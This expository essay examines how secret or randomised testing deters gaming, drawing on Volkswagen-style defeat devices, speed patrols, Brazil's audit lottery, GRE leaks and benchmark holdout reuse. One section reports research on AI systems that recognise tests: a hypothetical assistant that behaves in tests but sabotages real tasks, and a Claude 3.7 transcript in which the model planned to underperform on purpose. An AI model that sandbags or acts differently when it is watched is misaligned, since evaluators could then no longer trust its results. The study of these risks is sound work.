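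On-road tests are less repeatable than laboratory ones. In two runs on the same motorway route, Vehicle A emitted 0.41 grams per kilometre the first time and 0.81 the second, when it was in rush-hour traffic and cleaning its soot filter. That difference does not matter when a car emits ten times the limit, but it would matter a great deal to the manufacturer of a car near the limit. Conditions that are too easy can also hide the problem. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, Vehicle B averaged six times the limit but met it on flat stretches with the cruise control on. A realistic test therefore has to cover enough of normal use to include the conditions that raise emissions.

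The EPA's approach keeps more of the laboratory's precision, but it depends on carmakers not learning the test cycles. That may be hard to sustain, since, as Manheim argued, repeated use gives people a chance to work out what hidden measures are. The European approach does not depend on secrecy, but it works only as well as its tests match ordinary driving. A regulator can get some of the benefit of both by measuring ordinary driving on a route it has not announced.

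### Knowing the questions and recognising the occasion

A manufacturer can exploit a published cycle without a defeat device by tuning an engine to run cleanly at the speeds and loads in the test and neglecting the rest, an example of Goodhart's law. ICCT (2015) distinguished this use of legal loopholes, which follows the letter of the rules but ignores their purpose, from Volkswagen's illegal software. A tuned engine behaves the same way whenever the car drives under the test's conditions, so its owner gets at least some of the benefit. A car with a defeat device can behave differently in the laboratory and on the road, even at the same speeds and loads.

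New questions are a good remedy for tuning. They also work against a defeat device that identifies the test by its questions, as Volkswagen's largely did, because an unfamiliar series of speeds would make the software switch to its road settings in the laboratory. But several manufacturers used clues unrelated to the series of speeds. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture, and exceeded the carbon monoxide limit, whenever the air conditioning was on. Official tests at the time took place with it off, so the EPA would not have detected the excess emissions by changing only the speeds.

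Contag and colleagues found another example in the Fiat 500X, although Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test. After the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about the length of a standard test, the software cleaned the nitrogen oxide trap less often. Any shorter test would have missed the change, whatever speeds it included.

"How They Did It: An Analysis of Emission Defeat Devices in Modern Automobiles" argues that regulators cannot rely on exhaust measurements alone and should also examine the software. The paper describes a program that searched 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device of Volkswagen's type in 406. Someone testing a minister for manipulated values has no equivalent way to inspect the minister's mind.

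A minister who is faking can recognise a value test, as the Cadillac could recognise an emissions test. If the test presents dilemmas on a screen in a quiet room, she knows she is taking it, whichever dilemmas appear. She can answer by her former values for an hour and act on her new ones for the rest of the year. Observing her ordinary decisions is the equivalent of measuring a car's emissions on the road. A sincere minister would answer the same way in any setting, but her AI adviser might not. If the government questioned it about pensions, it might give the inspectors balanced answers and the minister slanted ones.

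### AI models that notice a test

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use the Volkswagen case to illustrate this danger in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They assume only that an AI system may behave as if it were reasoning strategically, not that it is conscious or has desires. They also describe an experiment in which nobody intended any deception. Researchers breeding digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, wanted to keep out those that multiplied too fast, so they checked copying rates in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly everywhere except in those episodes.

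A simple model shows why it matters whether an AI system can recognise a test. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that has built a coding assistant and thinks it equally likely to be aligned (aiming to write secure code) or misaligned (preferring to insert security holes). The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 real tasks only if no test reveals a security hole. Suppose first that a misaligned assistant inserts a hole in 1 per cent of tasks at random. Its chance of passing all the tests is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is very strong evidence that the assistant is safe.

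Now suppose the misaligned assistant can tell tests from real tasks. It is certain to pass, because it writes secure code in all 1,000 tests, and it can then sabotage all 10,000 real tasks. An aligned assistant would also have passed, so the company still has even odds that its assistant is aligned. Running more tests or new ones would not help if the assistant still recognised them.

If the assistant cannot tell tests from real work, it has to insert holes at the same rate in both. If it inserts them at random, the rate that gets the most holes into real work on average is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing the tests, after which it would insert about ten holes, so the expected number is fewer than four. Making the tests indistinguishable from real work therefore cuts the expected damage from 10,000 holes to about four, without the company hiding anything about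 how it tests. Those four could still matter if a single hole was enough to do serious harm.

Real models have shown the kind of recognition this argument depends on. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example in which Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in early 2025, was answering biology questions. It had read in the accompanying documents that a score above 50 per cent would prevent its release. It worked out the correct answers and planned to give some wrong ones, but then wrote that "this seems like a test of ethical behavior" and submitted the correct answers.

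A single transcript cannot show how common this is. The model dropped its plan to cheat because it suspected a test, but anyone who saw only its answers would have recorded an honest performance. The evaluators learned why it had not cheated only because the model had written down its reasoning.

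## Speed patrols and municipal audits: when unpredictability deters

Volkswagen's software could recognise a test while it was running. A driver who passes a hidden speed camera usually finds out only when the fine arrives, so if there are enough cameras, drivers have reason to keep to the limit everywhere. Police with only a few cameras may do better to publish where they are, because drivers will then slow down in those places. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when each policy is better.

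In the model, a road is Z miles long and the police can patrol G of those miles. A driver gains V from speeding along a mile and pays a fine of K if there is a patrol on it. Drivers know these numbers, and on each mile they compare the gain with the expected fine.

If the police hide G patrols at random along Z miles of road, each mile has a G/Z chance of containing one, so a fine of K gives an expected fine of K × G/Z per mile. Drivers obey the limit along the whole road if that is at least V, their gain from speeding on a mile, and otherwise speed along the whole road. If the police announce the locations, drivers slow down on the G patrolled miles, as long as K exceeds V, and speed everywhere else. Hiding the patrols therefore deters more speeding once G reaches VZ/K, and announcing them deters more below that.

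Suppose the road is 100 miles long, speeding is worth 1 per mile to drivers and the fine is 5, which puts the threshold at 20 patrols. With ten hidden patrols, the expected fine per mile is 5 × 10/100, or 0.5. That is half of what drivers gain, so they speed on all 100 miles. Announcing the ten locations would make them slow down on those ten miles. With 20 hidden patrols, the expected fine rises to 1, which is just enough to make drivers obey on all 100 miles. Announcing the 20 locations would protect only those 20 miles.

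The police can also announce part of the draw. If they say the ten patrols will all be somewhere on one 50-mile stretch, the expected fine there is 5 × 10/50, or 1, and drivers obey on all 50 miles. Lazear mentions a case from 2004, when the California Highway Patrol announced on television that it would be looking for drunk drivers on the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and the Nevada border.

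Even when patrols are hidden, only their locations are secret. Drivers know how many patrols there are, how large the fine is and that the locations are random, so this secret draw satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. Hiding the other facts too would be risky, because a fine deters only people who know about it. Concealing the number of patrols would help the police only if drivers overestimated it.

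A patrol in this model catches every speeder on its mile. If officers missed half of them, the expected fine would halve, and the police would need 40 hidden patrols to protect the road. A value test would probably miss many narrow changes in values. If such tests were also rare, the consequences of failing one would have to be very severe to deter anybody, which is hard to justify when the test makes many mistakes.

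### School tests and drivers who differ

Lazear was mainly interested in schools, where the miles of road become items of knowledge, the patrols become exam questions and V becomes the effort of learning one item. Students who find learning easy will study everything if any of it might come up, so the teacher should keep the questions secret. Students who find it very hard would respond to a secret exam by learning nothing, so it is better to tell them what to learn. Teachers often do this already. They give young children the ten words for Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general subject of an exam. Secrecy also works better when testing takes few resources, because the teacher can then ask so many questions that skipping any item becomes a bad risk for students.

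The all-or-nothing results for the road depend on every driver gaining the same amount from speeding. Suppose that on the road with ten patrols, some drivers gain only 0.4 per mile while the others still gain 1. The expected fine under hidden patrols is 0.5, which deters the first group on all 100 miles but doesn't deter the second group at all. Announced patrols deter everybody, but on only a tenth of the road. Hiding the patrols therefore prevents more speeding if more than a tenth of drivers belong to the first group.

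Lazear also considered cases where the effort needed to learn an item varies continuously. In one example there are 100 items, ten questions and a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer, and the effort per item lies between 0 and 1. If most items are near the high end, students learn an average of 2.5 items when they know the questions and 0.25 when they don't. If most are near the low end, they learn 7.5 when they know the questions and 9.75 when they don't. If the items are spread evenly across the range, students learn five either way.

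A minister who is faking her values is probably hard to deter. If she has a great deal to gain from a hidden loyalty, a small risk of being tested will not make her give it up. A government that could run only a few tests might then do better to concentrate them on a few known areas, such as borrowing and pensions, and accept that the others would be unprotected.

### Announced crackdowns on Belgian motorways

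Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) independently developed a similar idea in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*. They define a crackdown as heavier enforcement against an arbitrary group of people, whom the police warn in advance. They showed that crackdowns can reduce crime even if everybody knows the true odds of being caught. Criminologists had usually explained crackdowns as a bluff that makes people overestimate those odds.

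Their example has 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half will commit one unless they are certain to be caught. The police cannot tell them apart and can check only 50 people. If they choose those 50 at random, nobody is certain to be caught, and 50 people commit crimes. But suppose half of each group has brown eyes and half has blue, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes. All the brown-eyed citizens then obey the law, and only 25 blue-eyed citizens commit crimes. Crime halves with the same number of checks, even though the police still cannot tell the two groups apart.

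Whether this works in general depends on how people respond to a rising risk of being caught. If the first increase in risk deters the most people and each further increase deters fewer, the police should spread their checks evenly. If small risks deter hardly anybody and large ones deter many, they should concentrate them. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police almost never need more than two levels of enforcement. They also criticise Lazear for considering only schemes that leave the rest of the road, or the syllabus, unchecked. Keeping some risk everywhere is usually better, so a teacher might say that certain topics are less likely to come up without ruling them out.

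They tested the theory on police records from East Flanders in Belgium, which covered about 6.5 million passing vehicles between 2000 and mid-2003. The police announced some of their radar checks in newspapers, on the radio and online. Each announcement gave a section of motorway and a six-hour period, but not the direction of traffic or the exact place. The radar usually operated for only about three of the six hours. On the two main motorways, a driver's chance of passing the radar was 20 to 24 per cent during an announced period and 1 to 2 per cent at other times.

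The announcements reduced speeding, but not by much. On one motorway, where about 3 per cent of vehicles normally broke the limit, the number of speeders fell by between 5 and 15.5 per cent, depending on the statistical method. On the other, where the usual rate was about 5 per cent, it fell by between 8 and 18.7 per cent. Although the risk of being checked had risen at least 14-fold, more than four-fifths of the speeders kept speeding. Eeckhout and colleagues calculated that the programme was still roughly worth its cost, because tickets were cheap to process and speeding sometimes causes deaths.

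The police also behaved much as the theory predicts. When their annual budget for tickets more than doubled between 2000 and 2002, they increased the number of announced periods from 66 to 337 but kept the risk within each period about the same. This evidence is limited because the records contain only two levels of enforcement, so they cannot show what would have happened if the police had spread their checks evenly. However, speeding did not fall on the roads that the police had not named, which is evidence against the idea that announcements work just by reminding people of the police.

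Crackdowns work only if people cannot easily move out of the targeted group. Citizens cannot change their eye colour, and a Belgian driver who left the motorway would have had to use slow country roads. A manipulator has much more freedom. If a government announced that it would test finance ministers intensively this year, a foreign power could target the defence minister instead or wait until next year. If the government announced that the test would concentrate on pensions, the manipulator could work on another subject. This freedom is a strong reason to hide the draw, but neither model includes it.

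### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency, the CGU, began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Most later lotteries picked about 60 municipalities. By February 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Within each state, every eligible municipality has the same chance of being picked in a given lottery, 1.3 per cent on average. Mayors cannot predict how many lotteries there will be during their term, because the CGU has held as many as seven in one year and only one in another. Over a four-year term, the chance of an audit has ranged from 8.6 per cent in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4 per cent in Rio de Janeiro.

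After the draw, the CGU randomly selects projects from the previous three or four years and sends 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two. They go through the accounts, inspect building work and check that public services exist. They also publish their report and send copies to the police and prosecutors. A mayor has little time to prepare after the draw, and most of the relevant decisions have already been made. A test that examined a minister's decisions from the past year would have the same advantage over one that asked her to solve dilemmas at a future date.

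The CGU learns about corruption only in the places it audits, which makes it hard to measure whether audits reduce corruption. To get round this, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those having their first audit in the same round, using rounds between 2006 and 2013. Because the lottery picked municipalities at random, the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Auditors found about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption in the municipalities that had been audited before.

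The two groups faced almost the same odds of a future audit, so the mayors probably differed in what they believed about the risk. The effect of audits in neighbouring municipalities supports this. For each neighbour that the CGU had audited, corruption fell by a further 7.5 per cent in places with a local AM radio station, but did not fall detectably in places without one. Radio stations reported on audits nearby, so mayors could hear about them. The 8 per cent figure therefore probably understates the programme's effect, because the comparison municipalities had heard about audits too.

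Most of the effect seems to come from fear of legal punishment. An audit made a municipality about 20 per cent more likely to face a police operation against corruption or have its mayor convicted. Using a model of how mayors and voters behave, Avis and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to legal penalties and nearly all the rest to mayors' fear of losing votes. They estimate that raising the chance of an audit by 10 percentage points would reduce corruption by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors and 9.3 per cent among second-term mayors, although these figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions about mayors' beliefs.

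Avis and colleagues found no sign that mayors had instead learned to hide corruption better, which would be a form of gaming. Mayors did not switch between embezzlement, rigged contracts and inflated invoices, or move spending into areas where corruption is harder to spot. Second audits did not find less corruption when they covered the same areas of spending as the first. But these checks could not detect a mayor who had become more skilful at the same kind of fraud, a possibility that Avis and colleagues accept they cannot completely rule out.

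### Telling mayors that the risk has gone up

A more direct way to study deterrence is to raise the probability of an audit and tell people about it. Zamboni and Litschig (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, designed such an experiment with the CGU. In May 2009 the agency publicly drew 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the municipalities a year later. This raised their annual audit risk from about 5 per cent to about 25 per cent. It was effectively a crackdown on an arbitrary group, within which a secret draw decided who would be audited. The mayors knew the month of the audits, but this did not help them much because the auditors would examine purchases from the whole year.

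The warning greatly reduced corruption in public purchasing. Purchases with signs of corruption made up about 18 per cent of the audited money in municipalities at normal risk of audit, and about 8 per cent in those that had received the letter. These figures count the full value of any suspicious project, so the amounts stolen or wasted were lower. The sample was small, with 30 municipalities in one group and 90 in the other, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17 percentage points. Nearly all of the reduction came from purchases in which officials could limit who was allowed to bid. Open auctions were less corrupt to begin with and hardly changed.

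The same warning made no detectable difference to health services, although there was plenty to improve. In both groups, about half of the households that auditors interviewed said community health workers visited them less than once a month, the required minimum. The estimate is imprecise, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. Zamboni and Litschig suggest that health staff had little to fear. If patients complained that a clinic was often closed, staff could deny it, and auditors couldn't determine who was right. The worst penalty staff faced was losing their jobs. Purchasing officials, by contrast, risked fines and prison, and they had to document every step, which gave prosecutors evidence they could use in court.

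The warning did not affect payments to poor families either, but the rules for those payments were already working fairly well. With or without the warning, about 14 per cent of households received an amount that did not match their income. Neighbours and local officials can see roughly how much a family earns and how many children it has, so an audit adds little to the chance of being caught.

A value test is more like an audit of a clinic than an audit of a purchasing office, because a minister whose answers had changed could say she had learned something, and the tester could not prove otherwise. Raising the probability of such a test from 5 to 25 per cent might therefore achieve very little, however unpredictable the draw.

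Zamboni and Litschig could not tell whether corruption had moved elsewhere. The audits covered only certain federal funds, so officials could have stolen from the municipality's own revenue instead. They could also have waited until the year of higher risk was over.

### What a public lottery does for fairness

The CGU draws municipalities in public with the machines used for a popular national lottery, and television stations broadcast the results. An opposition mayor whose municipality is drawn cannot easily claim that the government targeted it for political reasons, and a minister in Brasília cannot exempt a friend. A public draw would also suit a value test, which a government could otherwise use to harass its critics. Bank supervisors instead kept their stress-test models secret, which gives a bank that fails much less chance to check whether the test was fair.

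Brazil's audits are fair partly because of the rules that apply after the draw. Auditors cannot add projects to their list on their own initiative, and they earn no bonus for finding problems. Mayors have five working days to respond to the draft report, and the auditors must say whether they accept the explanation. The process is not perfectly equal, since the odds differ between states and the CGU sends larger teams to places that have drawn many complaints. Neither evaluation surveyed mayors or the public about whether the lottery was fair, so its effect on perceived fairness is plausible but unmeasured.

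The Belgian police rotated between roads, although in Eeckhout and colleagues' theory, always concentrating on the same road could have deterred just as many speeders. Eeckhout and colleagues suspect that the police rotated to share the burden fairly. A government that tested only the ministers it already suspected might find more manipulated ministers per test, but every test would then be an accusation. If all ministers had the same chance of selection, being selected would not imply that a minister was under suspicion.

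### People who do not respond to penalties

All of these results concern people who know they are breaking a rule and can stop, such as a speeding driver or a mayor who takes bribes. The same is true of a minister who is hiding a new loyalty. But if a minister sincerely believes that she changed her mind for good reasons, the threat of a test gives her no reason to change it back, because she does not think there is anything to find.

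Besides corruption, auditors in Brazil recorded mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored medicines. Avis and colleagues found that an earlier audit had no clear effect on mismanagement. One explanation is that people do not choose to make such mistakes, so fear of an audit cannot easily prevent them. But mismanagement also rarely led to legal action, so officials may have ignored it because they saw little risk of punishment.

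Deterrence could still work on the manipulator. An AI company that risked losing its government contracts might take more care over what its system told ministers. But the government would have to show who was responsible, and a test of the minister's values can at best show that something has changed her. A foreign government might lose only the time it had spent on her.

The prospect of a test might also influence the minister before anyone has manipulated her. If she knew she could be tested at any point in her term, she would have a reason to get a second opinion on her adviser's briefings and keep a record of why she changed her mind. Lazear's model fits this case quite well, because these precautions take a little effort each time and a small risk may be enough to make them worthwhile. She has to start early, though, because once she trusts the adviser completely, she will see no need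 for them.

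## Exams and AI benchmarks: rotating the questions

An exam that is used once only has to stay secret until students sit it. Keeping questions secret is harder when they are reused, as the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that runs university entrance exams, learned in 1994. In November 1993, it had launched a computerised version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use to select students. The test was adaptive, meaning it gave a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Candidates could sit it on almost any day, because the software was supposed to give each of them a different test.

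Kaplan, a large test-preparation company, suspected that the test was reusing questions. In the second half of 1994, 22 of its employees took the test and reported the questions they remembered. By December Kaplan had a list of about 200 questions then in use, according to Motz (1997), in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, an opinion in the lawsuit that followed. Kaplan said the list covered 70 to 80 per cent of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994).

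That May, ETS had assured a New York State Senate committee that it used many pools of questions at once, but it had used one pool for nearly a year and then switched to another. *ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by FairTest, a group critical of standardised tests, reports, citing the court documents, that two ETS test developers had foreseen a year before the launch that candidates might memorise parts of the pool and combine them.

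ETS suspended the computerised test for the last week of December and offered it on fewer days for most of 1995. It began rotating several pools of questions and wrote new ones faster. It also studied how much the tests overlapped, how easily people memorised questions, how much this raised their scores and how to spot suspicious patterns of answers.

Within weeks of learning about the flaw, ETS also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. Motz thought Kaplan would have done nothing wrong if it had simply told ETS about the flaw. But Kaplan had also hired a public relations firm and written to the deans of 80 universities, and a court might find that it wanted to delay computerised testing until its own courses were ready. Viadero (1998) reported in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* that Kaplan paid $150,000 and promised not to do it again. In Park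 and Park's terms, Kaplan was a good hat with a commercial motive, and reporting the flaw was expensive. A government that wants outsiders to look for weaknesses in its value test should promise in advance not to sue them.

By the time of the settlement, ETS had corrected the flaw that Kaplan exposed, but the questions leaked again. According to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002), candidates in East Asia had been posting memorised questions on websites. ETS compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. It withdrew the computerised test there and went back to paper, a change expected to affect more than 55,000 students a year, according to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*. ETS could see this leak in its statistics because so many people took the test, so a government with 20 ministers could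 not detect a leak the same way.

### How quickly a pool wears out

Suppose a pool contains *N* questions and a computer draws *k* of them at random for each sitting. The chance that one sitting leaves out a particular question is 1 − *k*/*N*, and the chance that *m* sittings all leave it out is (1 − *k*/*N*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The share of the pool that has appeared at least once is therefore, on average,

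1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With a pool of 500 questions and 30 per sitting, 20 candidates who remembered everything could expect to recover 1 − 0.94<sup>20</sup>, or about 71 per cent, of the pool. If they passed it on, the next candidate could expect to recognise 21 of her 30 questions. The share recovered would fall to 46 per cent if they remembered only half of what they saw, or if they remembered everything but the pool were doubled to 1,000 questions. The 71 per cent is close to Kaplan's estimate, but this is partly luck, since the GRE did not draw its questions at random and Kaplan's employees forgot some of them.

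The operator of an AI adviser can store everything users tell it about a test. Suppose a government tests 20 ministers twice a year, giving each minister 40 dilemmas from a pool of 1,000 at each sitting. If all the ministers discuss their dilemmas with the same adviser, its operator will have about 80 per cent of the pool after a year. To keep that share below 20 per cent, the government would have to replace the pool after every five sittings, which means writing 8,000 dilemmas a year.

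Writing 40 new dilemmas for every sitting and never reusing them would take less work, at 1,600 dilemmas a year. Testing all the ministers at the same hour with the same 40 new dilemmas would take only 80 a year, and the date could still be a surprise. The paper version of the GRE worked like this, with four test dates a year and different questions each time. A pool saves work only if the tester reuses it, and the tester needs to reuse it largely because people are tested on different days.

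### Questions that come up too often

An adaptive test loses its usefulness faster than the formula suggests, because it does not choose questions at random. The software selects the question that should reveal the most about a candidate of roughly the ability shown so far. Questions that do this well come up constantly, while others hardly ever appear.

Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, showed how using some questions more than others weakens security. An item's exposure rate is the share of all tests in which it appears. The mean exposure rate is always *k*/*N*, the number of questions in a test divided by the number in the pool, whichever questions the software prefers. The share of questions that two candidates have in common is, on average, this mean plus the variance of the exposure rates divided by the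 mean. Overlap is therefore smallest when every question appears equally often, because the variance is then zero, and it rises when the software favours some questions.

In a simulation with 360 mathematics questions and 20 per test, the mean exposure rate was 5.6 per cent, so two candidates could have shared as little as one question. Without any control on how often each question was used, they shared about six, or 30 per cent. A bigger pool barely helps if the software selects questions by the same criteria. In another simulation that Chen and colleagues report, doubling the pool from 360 to 720 questions cut the overlap only from 37 to 34 per cent.

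The usual remedy is a method that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985. The tester sets a maximum exposure rate, such as 20 per cent, and simulates thousands of tests to see how often the software would pick each question. If it would pick a particular question in half of all tests, it is set to use that question only 40 per cent of the times it picks it, which lowers the exposure rate to 20 per cent. Otherwise it moves on to the next best question. The software then picks other questions more often, so the tester repeats the simulation and adjusts the percentages until no question exceeds the limit. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, a limit of 20 per cent brought the overlap below 10 per cent.

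The next best question reveals less about the candidate, so her score becomes less exact unless the test gets longer. *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* (2003) found a clear trade-off between controlling exposure and measuring precisely. Duffy, in *Objective Functions for Item Exposure Control in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, tried choosing questions with both aims in mind. The method worked, but its benefit was quite small. A value test would face the same trade-off. The most revealing dilemmas for the finance minister might be those that name the bank behind her adviser as the lender, so a tester would most want to use them but would also have the most reason to use them sparingly.

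Exposure control also does little against an organised group that shares questions. If all 360 questions in the simulated pool came up equally often, 20 people could still collect 68 per cent of them. Before the computerised GRE launched, an ETS test designer wrote that "no amount of exposure control" could rule out this kind of sharing.

### Measuring change with new questions

New questions solve the problem of leaks but make it harder to compare scores. Suppose last year's candidates answered 60 per cent of their questions correctly, and this year's answered 55 per cent of a new set correctly. This year's candidates may be weaker, or their questions may be harder. To find out which, testers include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both tests. If both groups got 65 per cent of the anchor items right, the groups are probably equally good and the new questions are harder.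 The testers then add about five points to this year's scores.

Anchors are used more than once, so they are more likely to leak than other questions in the test. *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* (2015) describes the worry that people who have seen such questions before will get inflated scores. Leaks can also distort everyone else's scores. If leaked answers raised this year's result on the anchors from 65 to 75 per cent, the tester would conclude that the candidates had improved and had scored only 55 per cent on the new set because it was extremely hard. The tester would then add about 15 points to all their scores instead of five.

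In a value test, the anchors would be dilemmas that the minister answered when she took office and answers again later. A manipulator who knew the anchors could leave her answers to them alone and change the rest. She would then answer the anchors as before but favour borrowing more often in the new dilemmas. Applying the logic of the exam, the tester would conclude that the new dilemmas made borrowing look more attractive. Adjusting the scores to make them comparable would then erase the evidence of manipulation.

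A partial defence is to give the new dilemmas to colleagues who do not use the adviser. If they don't lean towards borrowing, the wording of the dilemmas is not the cause. The tester could also replace a few anchors each time, so that consecutive tests share some dilemmas but the first and last share none. However, errors build up over successive comparisons. If each comparison is typically off by 2 points in a random direction, the total over nine is typically off by about 6, which could hide a slow change of values.

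### What the results give away

People can learn about a hidden test from its results, even if they never see the questions. The clearest evidence comes from machine-learning competitions, in which teams build models to make predictions, such as what a photograph shows. The organiser scores each entry against correct answers that are kept secret. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the score is a fair estimate of the model's performance only if the model does not depend on those answers. If a team keeps the changes that raise its score and drops those that lower it, the model starts to depend on them, and the score can keep rising while the model gets no better.

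A team can score well on a benchmark's hidden answers without any skill by submitting many sets of random guesses, keeping the sets that happen to score above average, and combining them by majority vote. The combined entry does no better than chance on any other questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that a hidden test can become misleading even when an analyst is not trying to cheat. They generated 10,000 records for building a model and another 10,000 as a hidden test set, or holdout. Each record had 10,000 random measurements and a random yes-or-no label, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. Their analyst built a model from up to 500 measurements that seemed related to the label, leaving out any for which the holdout did not confirm the relation. The model was over 63 per cent accurate on the holdout but only 50 per cent accurate on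 fresh data.

Each check of a measurement returned little more than a yes or no, but the information from repeated checks adds up. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a limit on how much this information can help someone fool the hidden test. A series of *k* yes-or-no verdicts can come out in at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> ways, so seeing them multiplies the chance of fooling the test by at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>.

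In the earlier example, a manipulator who had changed the minister's answers to 200 of 1,000 dilemmas had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of escaping a random draw of 40. If the tester reuses the same 40 dilemmas on different ministers and the manipulator learns each verdict, each one can at most double that chance. After ten verdicts it could be as high as 1,024 in 9,000, or about one in nine, and after 14 the limit no longer rules out certain escape. A real manipulator would probably learn more slowly than this worst case. Drawing new dilemmas before each sitting avoids most of the problem, because the manipulator then learns little about the next 40 from the verdict on the last.

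Verdicts also reveal less if nearly all of them are the same. A run of 100 verdicts with at most two failures has only 5,051 possible outcomes, fewer than the 8,192 for 13 verdicts with no limit on failures. A tester could therefore keep using a hidden set while ministers pass and retire it after the second failure.

### Adding noise to the answers

Dwork and colleagues used the same idea in their reusable holdout. An analyst has full access to the training set but can consult the hidden set only through a program called Thresholdout.

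1. The analyst asks about some quantity, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The program calculates it on both sets and checks whether the two results differ by more than a threshold, to which it has added a little random noise.
3. If they do not, it returns the result from the training set, which the analyst already had. The analyst learns only that the hidden set roughly agrees.
4. If they do, it returns the result from the hidden set with more random noise added, and takes one unit off a fixed budget. Once the budget has run out, it answers no more questions.

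The noise makes it hard to work out any individual record. One record in 10,000 can move an average by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, so a small random error can hide its effect while leaving the average almost exact. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing anyone's personal data. The number of questions Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the two sets disagree grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, the program's estimates were off by up to 4 percentage points but no longer rewarded the analyst for fitting noise. When some measurements did predict the label, the analyst still found them.

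The method satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle because it is public and only the hidden data and random noise are secret. It is much less suitable for testing one minister. With 40 dilemmas, a single answer can move the average by 2.5 percentage points, and enough noise to hide that would also hide a modest change in her values. The noise would also be hard to defend, because a random error could end her career, which is far more serious than a team losing a place in a competition.

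In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt proposed a simpler rule for competitions. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so the team cannot build on small, lucky gains. But according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), guaranteeing an error of no more than 0.01 would take about a million hidden examples, although the rule may do better in practice. The paper also notes that a competitor can defeat the rule by opening a new account for each submission. A foreign government that tried different approaches on different officials would have the same advantage, because it would learn something new from each official's first result.

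Keeping the results confidential would protect a value test better than noise, at least until a failure led to a visible inquiry or resignation.

### A random test for AI developers

The developer of an AI model has good reason to train it for whatever a well-known benchmark measures, since a high score attracts customers and investors. Hiding the questions does not prevent this, because a developer that knows a benchmark covers algebra and English grammar can work on those subjects and neglect everything else. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, ask how an evaluator could encourage developers to improve their models at everything that matters, even if the evaluator doesn't know what all of it is.

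Truong and colleagues study a case in which the evaluator knows some of the tasks that matter to society and the developer knows others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set can guarantee the best result for society if the evaluator is unaware of some tasks. The alternative is to publish the scoring rule and the method of drawing tasks, but not the tasks, and then score the AI model on one task drawn at random.

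The developer now has to guess what the evaluator might ask. Its best response is to train for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks the task is to come up. If those guesses match the tasks' real importance, the result is the best possible. The developer may even train for tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because it doesn't know which ones those are. A manipulator who overestimated the range of a value test would likewise leave more of the minister's values alone. For this to work, the tester must hide the whole pool and not just the questions drawn from it, because a manipulator who could read the pool would see what is missing.

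If the developer's guesses about the tasks' importance are wrong, society loses at most 4*B* × *d*, where *B* is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any task, and *d* is the distance between the guessed and real importance, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The loss can never exceed *B*, so this limit is useful only when *d* is below a quarter.

A score from a single task depends heavily on luck, so an evaluator who tests models regularly would rather use several. Drawing *k* tasks divides the variance of the score by about *k*, but also reveals *k* tasks to the developer each round. After *t* rounds, a developer that started with accurate guesses has seen *kt* tasks, and the limit on society's loss has risen to 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *F*), where *F* is the number of tasks that matter. If *F* is 400, the limit stops being informative once the developer has seen about 133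 tasks, which takes about 33 rounds at four tasks per round or about four rounds at 32.

New questions of the same kinds do not help, because the developer is learning which kinds the evaluator uses. The evaluator has to find gaps in the benchmark and add tasks that fill them. It can find gaps by, for example, following up users' complaints about failures that the benchmark did not predict. If the evaluator fills gaps fast enough, the developer's knowledge goes out of date, so the evaluator can use more tasks in each round.

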